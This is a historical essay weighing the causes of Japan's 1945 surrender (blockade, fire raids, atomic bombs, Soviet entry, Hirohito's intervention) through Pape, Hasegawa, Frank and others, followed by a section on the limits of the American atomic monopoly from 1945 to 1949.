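Both reasons Suzuki gave on the radio had arisen less than ten days earlier, but American submarines had been sinking Japan's merchant ships since early in the war, and B-29s had been burning its cities for five months. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that Japan gave in because its plan to resist an invasion had become hopeless, mainly as a result of the blockade and the Soviet attack. He set out the case at length in *Bombing to Win* (1996).

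### Punishment and denial

Pape studies coercion, by which he means making a government give in while it can still fight. *Punishment* does this by hurting the population, or threatening to, until the government can no longer accept the harm. *Denial* convinces the government that its military strategy will fail, so that more fighting would lose lives and gain nothing. The fire raids were punishment, and so were the atomic bombs, which added the threat of more to come. The threat of invasion was a means of denial, and so was the blockade, because it deprived the army of fuel and weapons.

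Pape argues that three developments convinced Japan's leaders that they could not hold the home islands. The blockade cut off their supplies, the loss of Okinawa brought Kyushu within range of American tactical aircraft, and the Japanese army's collapse against the Soviets in Manchuria suggested that the army at home would do no better. He considers the blockade the most important factor in the surrender and the Soviet attack the most important factor in its timing. He thinks Japan would probably have surrendered at roughly the same time in August even if the Americans had never bombed a city.

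To test this, Pape graded the danger to civilians and the danger of a successful invasion at each stage of the war, and looked at when Japan's leaders changed their minds. In the table, "limited" surrender means giving up most overseas possessions but not the home islands. "Flexible" means surrendering before an invasion, but only after trying for better terms. "Immediate" means accepting the American terms as they stood.

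| Event | Danger to civilians | Danger of successful invasion | Civilian leaders | Hirohito | Military leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1944, Marianas fall | Low | Low | None | None | None |
| November 1944, bombing from the Marianas | Medium | Low | None | None | None |
| March 1945, mass fire raids | High | Low | None | None | None |
| April 1945, landing on Okinawa | High | Medium | Limited | None | None |
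| June 1945, Okinawa falls | High | High | Flexible | Flexible | Limited |
| 6 August, Hiroshima | Very high | High | Immediate (some) | Immediate | Limited |
| 9 August, Soviet attack | Very high | Very high | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

Pape counts seven changes of position. At most two coincide with the bombing of Hiroshima, and none with the escalation of conventional bombing.

The last entry for the military leaders is the weakest in the table. Pape notes that they still wanted conditions after the Soviet attack and gave them up only because the emperor asked. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda were still arguing against the American terms on 14 August, so they did not act as if they thought resistance was hopeless. Pape points out that Anami could have stopped the surrender by resigning or refusing to endorse it. He may have held back because he privately doubted Ketsu-Go, or simply out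 of obedience to the emperor.

The date of Hirohito's last change of position is also uncertain, because Pape takes it from Kido's disputed testimony about 7 August. If the emperor did not decide until 9 August, this change belongs in the row for the Soviet attack, which would support Pape's argument.

Pape's ratings of the danger to civilians are too coarse to rule out an effect of the fire raids. He rates the danger as "high" from March until Hiroshima, although American bombers set out to finish destroying Japan's six largest cities between 14 May and 15 June. Hirohito turned towards negotiation a week after that. A finer scale would have shown the danger growing just before he changed his mind. Deciding between the two explanations requires looking at the reasons that he and others gave.

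### Ships, oil and food

Japan imported three-quarters of its most important raw materials and nine-tenths of its oil. Before the war, it estimated that it needed at least 5 million tons of merchant shipping to sustain a long war. It started with 6 million tons and built or captured another 4 million. American submarines caused most of the shipping losses after the US Navy corrected its faulty torpedoes and overcautious tactics. The navy had an average of 13 submarines on patrol in 1942 and 43 by October 1944. More than three-quarters of Japan's losses came before 1945, which implies that its fleet had shrunk below 3 million tons by then. By August 1945, only half a million tons remained.

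B-29s began dropping mines in Japan's coastal waters in late March 1945, and in the last four months of the war mines accounted for half of the shipping tonnage sunk, more than submarines did. Pape thinks the air force should have started mining as soon as it had bases within range, in June 1944 from China and in November from the Marianas. He argues that if this had cut off Japan's oil sooner, its war effort would have collapsed correspondingly sooner.

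Stockpiles delayed the effects of the blockade. In 1941 Japan held more than 40 million barrels of oil and expected to use 35 million a year. No oil reached the country after March 1945, and by July it had 800,000 barrels, about eight days' supply at the rate expected in 1941. Aluminium production that month was 8 per cent of its peak, weapons and ammunition 22 per cent, and aircraft engines 29 per cent, while motor vehicle production had stopped. New aircraft were so unreliable that 40 per cent of those on ferry flights never arrived.

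The blockade also caused hunger, so it was a form of punishment as well as denial. The average Japanese ate well below 2,000 calories a day in 1945. The government knew this and still ordered huge quantities of food set aside for the troops who would fight the invasion. Pape takes this as evidence that civilian suffering did not determine policy. But in June a report by the cabinet secretary gave the food shortage, along with the lack of munitions and ships, as a reason Japan could not continue the war.

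The worst of the hunger still lay ahead. A staff study for the American Joint Chiefs estimated that Japan had enough food at least until the end of 1945, but supplies would have shrunk over the winter. *Why Japan agreed to Unconditional Surrender*, an account of the options open to the Joint Chiefs, says that home food production was collapsing and that American bombers were about to switch from cities to railways. Japan had so few ships left that it depended on its railways to distribute food, and millions of people had fled the cities. Bombing the railways might therefore have killed far more people than the fire raids. An American landing in November would have worsened the shortage even without the bombing, because the Japanese army planned to take over the railways and move troops before civilian supplies.

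American commanders disagreed about whether to wait for the blockade to work. The National WWII Museum's *No Recipe for Victory* explains that the navy had long thought invading Japan was folly because the public would not accept the casualties. The army thought the public would not accept a long war and that an invasion would end it soonest. The Joint Chiefs put off the choice by continuing the blockade and bombing while preparing to invade.

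### The emperor's doubts about the defences

Pape's best evidence concerns June rather than August. On 8 June Hirohito was still committed to a decisive battle in the home islands. Four days later Admiral Kiyoshi Hasegawa reported to him on the navy's preparations. He said that the factories lacked materials, many of the weapons they made were defective, and the suicide units would not be able to cope with an invasion. Umezu predicted victory but admitted serious difficulties in defending the Tokyo plain.

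On 20 June Hirohito told Togo that these reports had convinced him to end the war without delay. Two days later he summoned the country's leaders and told them to consider alternatives to the army's plan. His August complaint about the beaches near Tokyo was similar. The army had promised him new divisions in fortified positions at Kujukuri by June, but the fortifications were still unfinished, and the troops would not be fully equipped until after mid-September.

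The shortages came largely from the blockade, so the evidence links the submarines fairly directly to the emperor's loss of confidence. But in the reconstruction of his August speech that Pape prints, Hirohito begins by saying, "I cannot bear to see my innocent people suffer any longer". Pape treats the military passage as the substance of the speech, which is reasonable given its length and detail, but the speech does not support his claim that civilian suffering hardly mattered.

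Pape is less convincing when he argues that Ketsu-Go really had become hopeless. He cites American estimates that about 25,000 Allied troops would die taking Kyushu, compared with 13,000 at Okinawa. Those estimates were out of date by August, when the Japanese build-up on Kyushu had made Marshall question the landing. Lieutenant-General Seizo Arisue, the head of army intelligence, still hoped that heavy American losses there would win Japan better terms. The blockade had ruined Japan's chances in a long war, but the army was preparing for a short battle and already had most of the men it needed.

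Pape also says that the defeat in Manchuria destroyed what remained of Japanese confidence, because the Kwantung Army was supposedly the country's best force. Suzuki did seem surprised when he heard how quickly Manchuria would fall. He asked, "Is the Kwantung Army that weak?", and said that the game was up. But Umezu and Hirohito already knew the army was weak, so they had less reason to draw conclusions about the home islands from its collapse.

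### What the fire raids did to policy

By the end of the war American bombers had attacked more than sixty Japanese cities. Asian Review of Books, reviewing Richard Overy's *Rain of Ruin* (2025), a history of the bombing and the surrender, gives two reasons for such attacks. An enemy's ability to fight depends on its factories and their workers, so planners could come to regard the workers as targets too. They also hoped that destroying cities would weaken the public's will to fight. Overy's publisher, Penguin, says he wants readers to rethink the role of bombing in the last stage of the war, and examines how scientists, airmen and politicians came to accept the mass killing of civilians as normal.

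Pape argues that the US Army Air Forces switched to fire raids because they wanted to show that bombing could win the war. The navy could already point to the ships it had sunk, but a raid on an aircraft factory produced few results that anyone could count. Photographs of a burned city and figures for the square miles destroyed were much more impressive.

The timing of Japan's decisions suggests that the raids did not achieve their purpose. In March, while Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe burned, Japan's civilian leaders mainly discussed a separate peace with China. Wilson asks why, if Hiroshima's destruction caused the surrender, the destruction of 66 other cities had not. Estimates of deaths from those raids range from 330,000 (Wilson) to 900,000 (Pape). Even the lower figure is several times the toll at Hiroshima.

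Several leaders openly accepted such losses. At the imperial conference of 9–10 August, Hiranuma asked what the army would do about atomic bombs. Umezu answered that it was taking measures, but that air raids would never make it surrender. *Japan's Last Ditch Force* (Correll, 2020) quotes Admiral Takijiro Onishi, the deputy chief of the naval staff, as promising victory if the country was prepared to sacrifice 20 million lives. Hasegawa thinks that even Togo, who wanted peace, would have let millions more Japanese die to preserve the *kokutai*.

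Suzuki, the main witness on the other side, told American air force interrogators that the B-29s alone had convinced him that Japan should sue for peace. Pape replies that if this were true, Suzuki would have called for surrender in March. Suzuki did not become prime minister until April, so that date is unfair to him, but he did not call for surrender in April or May either. His interrogators also wanted to hear that bombing had won the war.

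Pape makes a good case that the fire raids mostly destroyed industrial capacity that Japan could no longer use. Those who believe the raids worked usually say they reduced production and morale. The fires did destroy thousands of small workshops that supplied parts to the big factories, and drove about 8.5 million people, many of them workers, into the countryside. But production had begun to fall before the main raids. The aircraft plant at Ota, which had once made 300 planes a month, was making fewer than 100 before the first bomb hit it in February 1945, because the blockade had cut off materials. Undamaged factories stood idle for the same reason.

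The effect on morale is harder to judge. The Strategic Bombing Survey believed that low morale was quickly becoming an important influence on Japan's rulers by the time they surrendered. Two-thirds of the people who had experienced the bombing told its interviewers that they had been intensely afraid. Yet absenteeism averaged about 8 per cent between January and August, much the same as in the United States. There were no mass demonstrations, and the authorities prosecuted only 325 people in 1945 for statements against the war. More than two-thirds of the population expected enslavement, starvation or annihilation if Japan lost, so fear of the bombers did not necessarily make people want to surrender.

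### Konoe, Yonai and the fear of revolt

A ruler who accepts the deaths of his subjects may still fear that the survivors will overthrow him. Hasegawa says that if the atomic bombs worried Hirohito, Kido and Konoe, it was because the devastation might set off a popular revolt and bring down the monarchy. The same fear could have made hunger and fire raids politically important, even though neither had produced an uprising. *The Specter of Revolution*, a study of the domestic sources of the surrender, notes that scholars have written mainly about Japan's military situation.

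In February 1945, when Hirohito was consulting senior statesmen about the war, Konoe had warned him about revolution. Konoe believed that communist sympathisers had infiltrated the lower and middle ranks of the army and would use defeat to seize power. Pape says this fear was one reason Konoe opposed surrender. Historians more often read the warning as a plea to end the war quickly, before prolonged hardship made a revolution more likely. Pape says there was apparently no evidence for the infiltration, though Kido thought Konoe's fears were exaggerated but not baseless.

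The government took dissent seriously. The military police had grown from 1,400 men in 1937 to 24,000 in 1945. In April 1945 Anami ordered the arrest of some 400 people suspected of wanting to end the war, including a former ambassador to Britain and a senior judge. These measures help explain why so few people protested, so the lack of protest is poor evidence of what the public felt. They also suggest that the authorities were well able to control any unrest.

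Yonai's remark of 12 August that the atomic bombs and the Soviet entry were "in a way a godsend" is the clearest sign that fear of unrest influenced a member of the Supreme War Council. If he meant it literally, he wanted peace because of conditions at home, and the events of August merely gave him a way to get it without saying so. He said this privately, before the surrender, so he had little reason to please an American interrogator. But he already favoured surrender, so his remark explains why he welcomed the chance and not what changed the minds of people who had been less willing. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda never shared his view.

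Fear of revolt also gave Japan's leaders a reason to hesitate to surrender. In April, Hideki Tojo, the former prime minister, had threatened a military coup if Japan accepted unconditional surrender. Until August, the army was a more immediate danger than hungry civilians to a government that sought peace.

### Why the second week of August?

All these pressures had existed for months, so it is hard to see how they explain when Japan surrendered. Pape answers that people who ask only about the date miss the larger question of why Japan surrendered before an invasion. The decision developed in stages from April, and by the end of July even the army was willing to accept the Potsdam terms with conditions attached. This is a good reply to the view that the bomb made a determined government suddenly give up. But Pape himself explains the date by the Soviet attack rather than the blockade.

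Slow pressure can still produce a sudden decision if it reaches a limit, such as the day the fuel runs out, but none of the known limits fell in the second week of August. In April the chiefs of staff had expected the oil to last only until June, yet they kept preparing to resist the invasion when June came. The worst hunger was months away. The army planned to be ready for the landing by the end of August and expected the Americans on about 1 October. If anything, its schedule was a reason to wait, because the divisions near Tokyo would be better equipped in September.

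The slower pressures of blockade, firebombing and fear of unrest explain why, by June, Hirohito wanted to end the war. He did not impose a decision then, partly because the army might have refused to obey. Toyoda said after the war that he could not be sure the navy would have accepted an order from the emperor to stop fighting before the Soviet Union intervened. Hirohito also still hoped that Moscow would help him get better terms than the Allies had offered.

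Fear of unrest may have influenced the timing once, when the American leaflets of 14 August led Kido and Suzuki to bring that day's conference forward. By then Hirohito had decided to accept the Potsdam terms.

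## What it means to call one cause of the surrender decisive

By June the blockade and the fire raids had helped to turn Hirohito towards peace, and between 6 and 9 August his government faced two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion. Historians who call one of these causes decisive don't all mean the same thing. The word has at least four meanings in this debate:

- *Necessary by a given date*: without the event, Japan would still have been fighting on that date.
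- *Sufficient, given everything else*: with the rest of the war as it was, the event would have brought surrender even if the other great shock of August had never happened.
- *Hastening*: Japan was going to surrender anyway, and the event brought the day forward.
- *Changing a particular mind*: the event won over someone whose consent the surrender required.

The same event can pass one of these tests and fail another. J. Samuel Walker, whose survey of the scholarship History News Network summarises, thinks the bombs were probably not necessary to end the war before the Americans' planned landing on 1 November. But he thinks they were necessary to end it as early as possible, which saved American lives, perhaps several thousand.

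A cause that only hastened the surrender could still have had a large effect. Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, criticises another writer for calling the bombs unnecessary without asking whether it mattered if Japan surrendered on 15 August or 31 October. He cites estimates that about 100,000 people died each week while the war continued, many of them civilians on the Asian mainland. At that rate, more than a million people would have died in the eleven weeks between those dates.

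A surrender can also be *overdetermined*, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Suppose the bombs and the Soviet attack would each have ended the war in August on their own. Neither was then necessary, because Japan would have surrendered even if only the other had happened. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither had any effect.

An underlying cause makes an outcome likely over months or years, while a trigger makes it happen at a particular moment. Pape thinks the blockade was the main underlying cause of the surrender and the Soviet attack was the main trigger. A trigger explains little besides the date if another shock would have had the same effect a few weeks later.

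### Four cases and a deadline

Historians test these claims by imagining August 1945 without the bombs, without the Soviet attack, or without either. They usually ask whether Japan would have surrendered by 1 November. The table gives their answers.

| Case | Hasegawa | Frank | Bernstein | U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | Surrender in mid-August, as happened | The same | The same | The same |
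| Bombs only | No, though he is unsure what further bombs would have done | Yes, by the end of August or very early September | Outside his argument, which concerns alternatives to the bomb | Yes, by implication |
| Soviet entry only | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, between early September and early October | Yes, "far more likely than not" | Yes, by implication |
| Neither | Rejects the Survey's claim | Probably, between the end of August and the end of October | Rejects the Survey's claim; doubts that any single alternative would have worked promptly | Probably, and certainly by 31 December |

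Frank gives the bombs more weight than the Soviet attack, but he thinks Japan's government would probably have surrendered by the deadline without them. In his view, the bombs hastened the surrender and made the generals readier to accept it. He and Hasegawa disagree about more than which event mattered most. Frank thinks Japan's rulers were already close to a crisis that would have forced them to act, while Hasegawa thinks they would have kept waiting for Moscow.

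Frank also thinks historians should drop the deadline. He argues that the Japanese build-up on Kyushu would have stopped the Americans from carrying out the landing as planned. The date is still convenient for comparing forecasts, but Japan's failure to surrender by then would not necessarily have led to an invasion.

His forecast of what would have happened without either event depends on the Americans' order of 11 August to switch from bombing cities to bombing railways. He expects that within about two weeks people would have begun to flee the big cities in search of food, and that Hirohito would have stepped in for fear of losing the throne. Elsewhere in the same commentary he is less certain, saying that the outcome of such a confrontation with the army is unclear and that a longer debate would have given rebel officers more time to organise.

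The Survey made the boldest claim, that Japan would have surrendered without either the atomic bombs or the Soviet entry into the war. If so, Japan should also have surrendered after either one alone, unless the extra pressure somehow made it hold out longer. Hasegawa and Frank both accept Bernstein's earlier finding that the Survey's own evidence did not support the claim. Most of the Japanese officials it interviewed had not said what it concluded, and Hasegawa thinks their testimony overwhelmingly shows how much the bombs and the Soviet entry mattered. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Bombers Defeated Japan* adds that the forecast assumed a steep increase in conventional bombing that had not yet begun.

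Frank suspects that the United States Strategic Bombing Survey had a better argument and chose not to make it. Its reports contained evidence about the planned attack on Japan's railways, which might have forced a surrender by starving millions of civilians. Investigators who wanted to improve the air force's reputation had good reason not to draw attention to this. The Survey's summary report says that the Survey had "not undertaken to write a history of the Pacific war", but it also gives dates by which it claims Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bombs.

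Bernstein quotes a more useful observation from another of the Survey's volumes, that defeat is a military event but "the recognition of the defeat is a political act", whose timing depends only partly on the military situation. Hasegawa made the same distinction in an interview with Stars and Stripes. Figures for ships, oil and aircraft can show that Japan had lost the war, but not when its leaders would have admitted it.

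It is hard to imagine the war with the bombs but without Soviet entry, because Stalin was going to attack anyway. Hasegawa thinks that if the Soviet Union had not attacked on 9 August, Japan would most likely have waited for Moscow's answer until the attack came in the middle of the month, and then surrendered. That would only have delayed what happened. He is much less sure what Japan would have done if the Soviet Union had never attacked. He is confident that two bombs alone would not have brought surrender, but he can't say whether the seven more due by November would have broken Japan's resolve or strengthened it.

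In this case, Frank expects the government in Tokyo to surrender quickly after the two bombs, but he thinks Japanese commanders overseas would probably have fought on until the Soviets intervened. The government's surrender might therefore have come well before the fighting stopped.

In the opposite case, Soviet entry without the bombs, the forecast depends on when Stalin would have attacked. Frank assumes that without Hiroshima Stalin would have waited another ten days to two weeks. Hasegawa thinks Stalin brought the attack forward by only 48 hours. Truman wrote in his diary in July that Stalin had promised to be at war with Japan by 15 August, which falls between the two estimates. A shorter delay than Frank assumes would make his forecast earlier, perhaps late August.

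Asada says only that with Soviet entry alone, Japan might not have surrendered before 1 November. Hasegawa treats this as a serious disagreement with Bernstein, who considered a surrender in that case far more likely than not. But the two statements are compatible, since both would be true if the chance of surrender was, say, three in four. We would need historians' probabilities to tell how far they disagree, and they seldom give any.

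### An example with invented chances

Suppose that somebody did assign a probability of surrender by 1 November to each of the four cases. The following figures are invented and make no claim about 1945:

- Neither event: 10 per cent
- Bombs only: 30 per cent
- Soviet entry only: 50 per cent
- Both events: 90 per cent

Together the two events raise the chance from 10 to 90 per cent, a gain of 80 points. The share of this gain credited to each event depends on which is counted first.

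| Order of counting | Added by the bombs | Added by Soviet entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs first | 20 points (10 to 30) | 60 points (30 to 90) | 80 points |
| Soviet entry first | 40 points (50 to 90) | 40 points (10 to 50) | 80 points |

Soviet entry contributes three times as much as the bombs if the bombs are counted first, but the two contribute equally if Soviet entry is counted first. The facts of the war are the same in both rows. The bombs alone add 20 points and Soviet entry alone adds 40, but together they add 80. The extra 20 points arise only when both events occur, and each method of counting assigns them to whichever event comes second.

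Counting the events in the order they happened doesn't solve the problem, because it credits the whole joint effect to the later event, and Nagasaki came after the Soviet attack. Averaging the two orders gives 30 points to the bombs and 50 to Soviet entry, but this is only a convention for sharing credit.

On these figures, the chance of surrender was 90 per cent with both events, 50 per cent without the bombs and 30 per cent without Soviet entry. Neither event was sufficient, since each alone left at least an even chance that Japan would still be fighting. Both mattered a great deal, and Soviet entry mattered more on most ways of counting. But no single event was *the* decisive cause, and if these were the true chances, more documents would not reveal one.

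The surrender would be overdetermined if the bombs alone gave an 85 per cent chance of it and Soviet entry alone also gave 85 per cent, with the other two figures unchanged. Whichever event we counted first would add 75 points, and the other would add only 5. Each would look almost irrelevant to someone who imagined removing it alone, because the chance would fall by only 5 points.

The real events may have worked together as they do in the first set of figures. Frank quotes the popular historian Hando, who said that Soviet entry ended the politicians' hopes of a negotiated peace, while the atomic bombs ended the military's vision of a fight to the finish. If Japan's leaders had two ways to avoid accepting the Allied terms, and each event removed one of them, then either event alone would have left them a reason to continue. The claim about the bombs is the weak part of this account, because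 Anami, Umezu and Toyoda kept arguing for the fight after both bombs.

### The emperor's intervention

On 9 August, the Supreme War Council and the cabinet failed to agree even though both bombs had been dropped and the Soviet Union had attacked. This is what Hasegawa means when he says that neither the bombs nor the Soviet attack was a "knock-out punch". Even together, they did not automatically produce a surrender. Hirohito's decision was the immediate cause because it broke the deadlock.

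The bombs and the Soviet attack are supposed to have caused Hirohito's decision to intervene, so anyone who lists all three and divides the credit among them counts the same influence twice. Yet outside pressure alone did not determine the decision, since Hirohito could have kept to custom and let the deadlock continue. Hasegawa gives much of the credit for his intervention to men below the top rank, among them Sakomizu, Togo's deputy Matsumoto, Yonai's confidant Takagi, and the secretaries of Suzuki and Kido. Bernstein calls the emperor the "keystone in the arch" and finds it hard to believe that Japan could have surrendered in August without his commitment.

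Frank divides the surrender into two steps. Someone with legitimate authority had to decide on it, and then the armed forces had to obey. After reading Hasegawa's book, he changed his mind about what broke the will of the military leaders in Tokyo, and he now ranks the emperor's intervention above the bombs.

Kawabe's diary supports him. Kawabe, the deputy chief of staff, had responded to the Soviet attack with plans for a military dictatorship, but when he learned of Hirohito's decision he wrote, "Alas, everything is over." He also admitted that, if asked, he could not have promised the emperor victory either. According to Frank, Anami said he obeyed because of the emperor's personal plea and mentioned neither the bombs nor the Soviet Union. His secretary, Colonel Saburo Hayashi, told American interrogators that the Soviet entry had strengthened Anami's feeling that the war must end soon.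 Both accounts may be true, because Anami may have privately thought Japan should stop fighting and still needed an order before he would stop.

Even then, the armed forces were not certain to obey. The army did not receive a cease-fire order until 17 August. The next day, when the garrison on Shimushu was close to defeating the Soviet landing, its superiors told it to stop fighting except in self-defence. Frank infers that they feared one local victory might undo the surrender elsewhere. He thinks Soviet entry into the war mattered most at this stage, because it was the best argument for persuading the commanders on the Asian mainland to obey.

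If "decisive" means changing the mind of someone whose consent was necessary, the decisive cause varied from person to person. Frank and Hasegawa agree that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to move Togo's group, but they still disagree about what moved Hirohito. The emperor was the main influence on the generals in Tokyo, and the Soviet attack probably helped persuade those overseas.

### A promise about the throne, and Stalin's signature

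The pressure needed to make Japan surrender also depended on what the Allies demanded. An early draft of the Potsdam Proclamation said that Japan's future government might include "a constitutional monarchy under the present dynasty". Hasegawa thinks the war might have ended sooner, possibly without the atomic bombs, if Truman had kept that wording and asked Stalin to sign the proclamation.

He doesn't claim that Japan would have accepted at once. The army would still have insisted on its other three conditions, and might have rejected a constitutional monarchy as incompatible with the *kokutai*. But the promise would have strengthened those who wanted peace, and they would have seen from Stalin's signature that delay could bring harsher terms.

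Frank thinks the promise could just as easily have had the opposite effect. Togo had already refused when Sato urged him in July to surrender on that condition alone. Some leaders also saw the proclamation, which already offered more than Germany had received, as a sign of American weakness. Yonai said that America was becoming isolated and that there was no need to rush. Suzuki told advisers that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do". A further concession might have encouraged them to hold out for more.

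This is strong evidence about the last days of July, before the bombs and the Soviet attack. It is weaker evidence about 9 August, when Togo, Suzuki and Yonai were willing to accept the terms if the emperor's position was safe. If the proclamation had already promised that, they would have had most of what they wanted, and the quarrel over the Byrnes note might have been shorter, though the army's conditions would have remained. Frank accepts that the promise might have strengthened their position after Hiroshima.

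The two historians also disagree about why the promise disappeared. Hasegawa blames Truman and Byrnes, and lists General Marshall and Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, among those who would have preferred to keep it. But as Frank points out, the Joint Chiefs, who included both men, recommended removing the clause on 18 July. A committee that advised them had warned that some Japanese might think the Allies meant to depose or execute Hirohito and enthrone a relative, while others might take the clause as permission to continue emperor worship. Officers in the War Department's Operations Division disagreed, and argued that acceptance of the terms would probably depend on a clear statement about the emperor.

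If Stalin had signed the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, he would have ended Japan's hope of Soviet mediation without a single Soviet soldier crossing a border. This hypothetical separates the diplomatic effect of Soviet hostility from the military one. If Hasegawa is right that the diplomatic effect mattered more, Stalin's signature should have had much of the invasion's effect. Frank replies that Stalin would never have done anything that might end the war before he could seize the territory promised at Yalta, and credits Hasegawa's own research with showing this.

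The surrender terms also complicate any counterfactual about the bomb. Hasegawa argues that having the bomb allowed Truman to demand unconditional surrender without Stalin's help, so the revisionist claim that it delayed the surrender deserves serious consideration. On that view, the Americans might have offered softer terms in July if they had never built the bomb, but not if they had built it and chosen not to drop it. Frank notes, however, that Leahy told the Joint Chiefs on 17 July that removing the promise was under consideration, four days before Truman received the full report of the bomb test. The bomb may have made it easier to decide to remove the promise, but it was probably not the only reason.

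### What the sources cannot settle

Japanese officials burned records, and they probably never wrote down much of what they thought or said. Frank suspects this because a written remark about ending the war could have endangered its author. He therefore values the American intercepts highly. Nobody could alter them afterwards to protect a reputation, but they record what Tokyo told its diplomats and commanders, not what Hirohito and Kido said to each other on the afternoon of 9 August.

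Self-interest is one problem with the later testimony. Another is that some of the most quoted remarks are guesses rather than memories. Kido once said that "with the atomic bomb alone we could have brought the war to an end". He had watched the surrender from closer than almost anyone, but he could only guess, as historians do, what would have happened without the Soviet attack.

Counting opinions doesn't help much either. Hasegawa collected twelve statements by Japanese leaders about the causes of the surrender. By Frank's count, two gave priority to the bombs, three to Soviet entry, and seven named both. Frank objects that other men's opinions are poor evidence of what moved Hirohito. As Hasegawa notes, the leaders who cited the bombs or Soviet entry as grounds for peace in the council and cabinet did so only after the Soviet attack, so their remarks can't show how they would have reacted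 to the bombs alone.

The meaning of even a contemporary record can depend on who took the notes and who translated them. Umezu's remark that Soviet entry did not invalidate Ketsu-Go survives in two translated records, which Frank gives in his notes. In one, Umezu says the situation was unfavourable but that Japan need not give up the chance of "one last blow". In the other, he says only that Soviet entry "did not create a situation calling for unconditional surrender". The first supports Frank's reading. The second is also consistent with being ready to surrender but wanting better terms, the position Umezu was defending that night.

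Hirohito's two rescripts are weak evidence of his motives. The broadcast rescript of 14 August named the bomb, while the rescript of 17 August to the armed forces named the Soviet entry into the war. Frank explains the difference by noting that officials drafted the second at the same time as the first, for overseas commanders whom they expected to resist. This is convincing, but the first rescript also had an audience to persuade, and Frank still counts it as evidence that the bomb moved Hirohito. The only reason that appears in both rescripts is the situation at home.

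## What the United States could do with its atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States came out of the war as the only country with atomic bombs, but by the official count it had only two in 1945. To have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, a lead large enough to dominate the world, it would have needed enough bombs and aircraft to defeat the Soviet Union, or at least to make Stalin expect defeat. It would also have needed a government prepared to carry out its threats.

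Many Americans assumed that sole possession of the bomb was enough to deter or answer any Soviet attack, according to *The Sandia Pioneers* (Abrahamson 2002), a history of the army engineers who learned to assemble the weapons. Meanwhile, the army shrank from eight million men to four million within five months of Japan's surrender. General Groves, who still ran the bomb project, knew how little the country had in reserve.

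### Bombs, assembly teams and aircraft

The official figures in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The higher estimates come from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The official count is probably the better guide, since the departments that released it held the records.

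| Year | Bombs, official count | Combined yield in kilotons | Bombs, NRDC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

On the official figures, the United States built 13 bombs for its stockpile in the first three years and 166 in the next two. Groves had expected much faster production. In a memo reproduced in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, he forecast three bombs in August, rising later to five a month. Even without the increase, that rate would have produced about fifty bombs by the end of 1946. But after the surrender many of the scientists returned to civilian jobs, and technical trouble threatened the Hanford reactors that made the plutonium. When Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, someone in the room thought he looked "grim and gray".

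The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey had equated the Hiroshima bomb with 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs. By that measure, the 13 bombs the United States had in 1947 could do as much damage as about 27,000 tons, less than American bombers dropped on Japan in July 1945. The 170 bombs it had in 1949 were equivalent to about 360,000 tons, or roughly three months of bombing at the rate the air force had planned for Japan.

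Nobody could keep these bombs ready for use. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Robert Oppenheimer as director of the Los Alamos laboratory, said, "We had lousy bombs." The main American weapon after the war was Fat Man, the Nagasaki design. Its batteries took 24 hours to charge, and after three days the crew had to take off the bomb's casing to recharge them. Heat from the plutonium core would soften the surrounding explosive within hours, so the core had to go in last. The initiator, which supplied the neutrons that started the chain reaction, contained polonium that lost half its strength about every four months. A team of scientists needed about a week to put one bomb together.

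In August 1946 Bradbury warned Groves that the country had no organisation able to assemble a bomb at short notice. Groves had already begun to set one up at Sandia Base in New Mexico, and its young officers eventually cut assembly time from days to hours. They held their first big rehearsal in November 1947, more than two years into the monopoly. They flew the parts of six bombs and a portable building to an airfield in Utah, where they finished the assembly and handed the bombs to the aircrews. Abrahamson explains that they had to practise at a distant airfield because the B-29 could not fly from the American mainland to the Soviet Union and back. In a war, the teams would have had to work at whatever overseas bases they could get.

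Only specially modified B-29s could carry the bomb. Jacob Battle, writing for West Point, counts 22 of them in 1947. *April 11, 1950 -- Manzano Base, New Mexico*, an account of a bomber crash, gives 32 for June 1948, all in the 509th Bomb Group. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives more than 120 by January 1949, along with six bomb assembly teams. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned the bombs, and the air force had no access to them in peacetime.

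The aircrews were not ready either. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, to report on his bombers. *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command* (Meilinger, 2014) recounts that Kenney seemed ill informed. The aviator Charles Lindbergh then inspected the command and found its men too inexperienced in their primary mission. General Curtis LeMay took over in October and ordered every bomber that could fly to make a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio. He later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that not one crew completed the mission as briefed.

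Much of this weakness resulted from American choices. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, an official Air Force history, dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, halfway through the monopoly. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, argue that the monopoly allowed the United States to avoid hard choices about military policy, since its possible enemies were far away and it could expect to punish any aggressor from the air. The monopoly therefore reduced the pressure to build the forces that would have made it more useful.

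### What the war plans expected

In September 1945 air force planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. The stockpile passed 123 in 1949 and 466 in 1952. Abrahamson cites a later estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, a number the United States did not have until 1951. American planners thought that without a devastating atomic response, the Soviet army could reach the Rhine within a day and quickly occupy all of Europe except Britain and Scandinavia.

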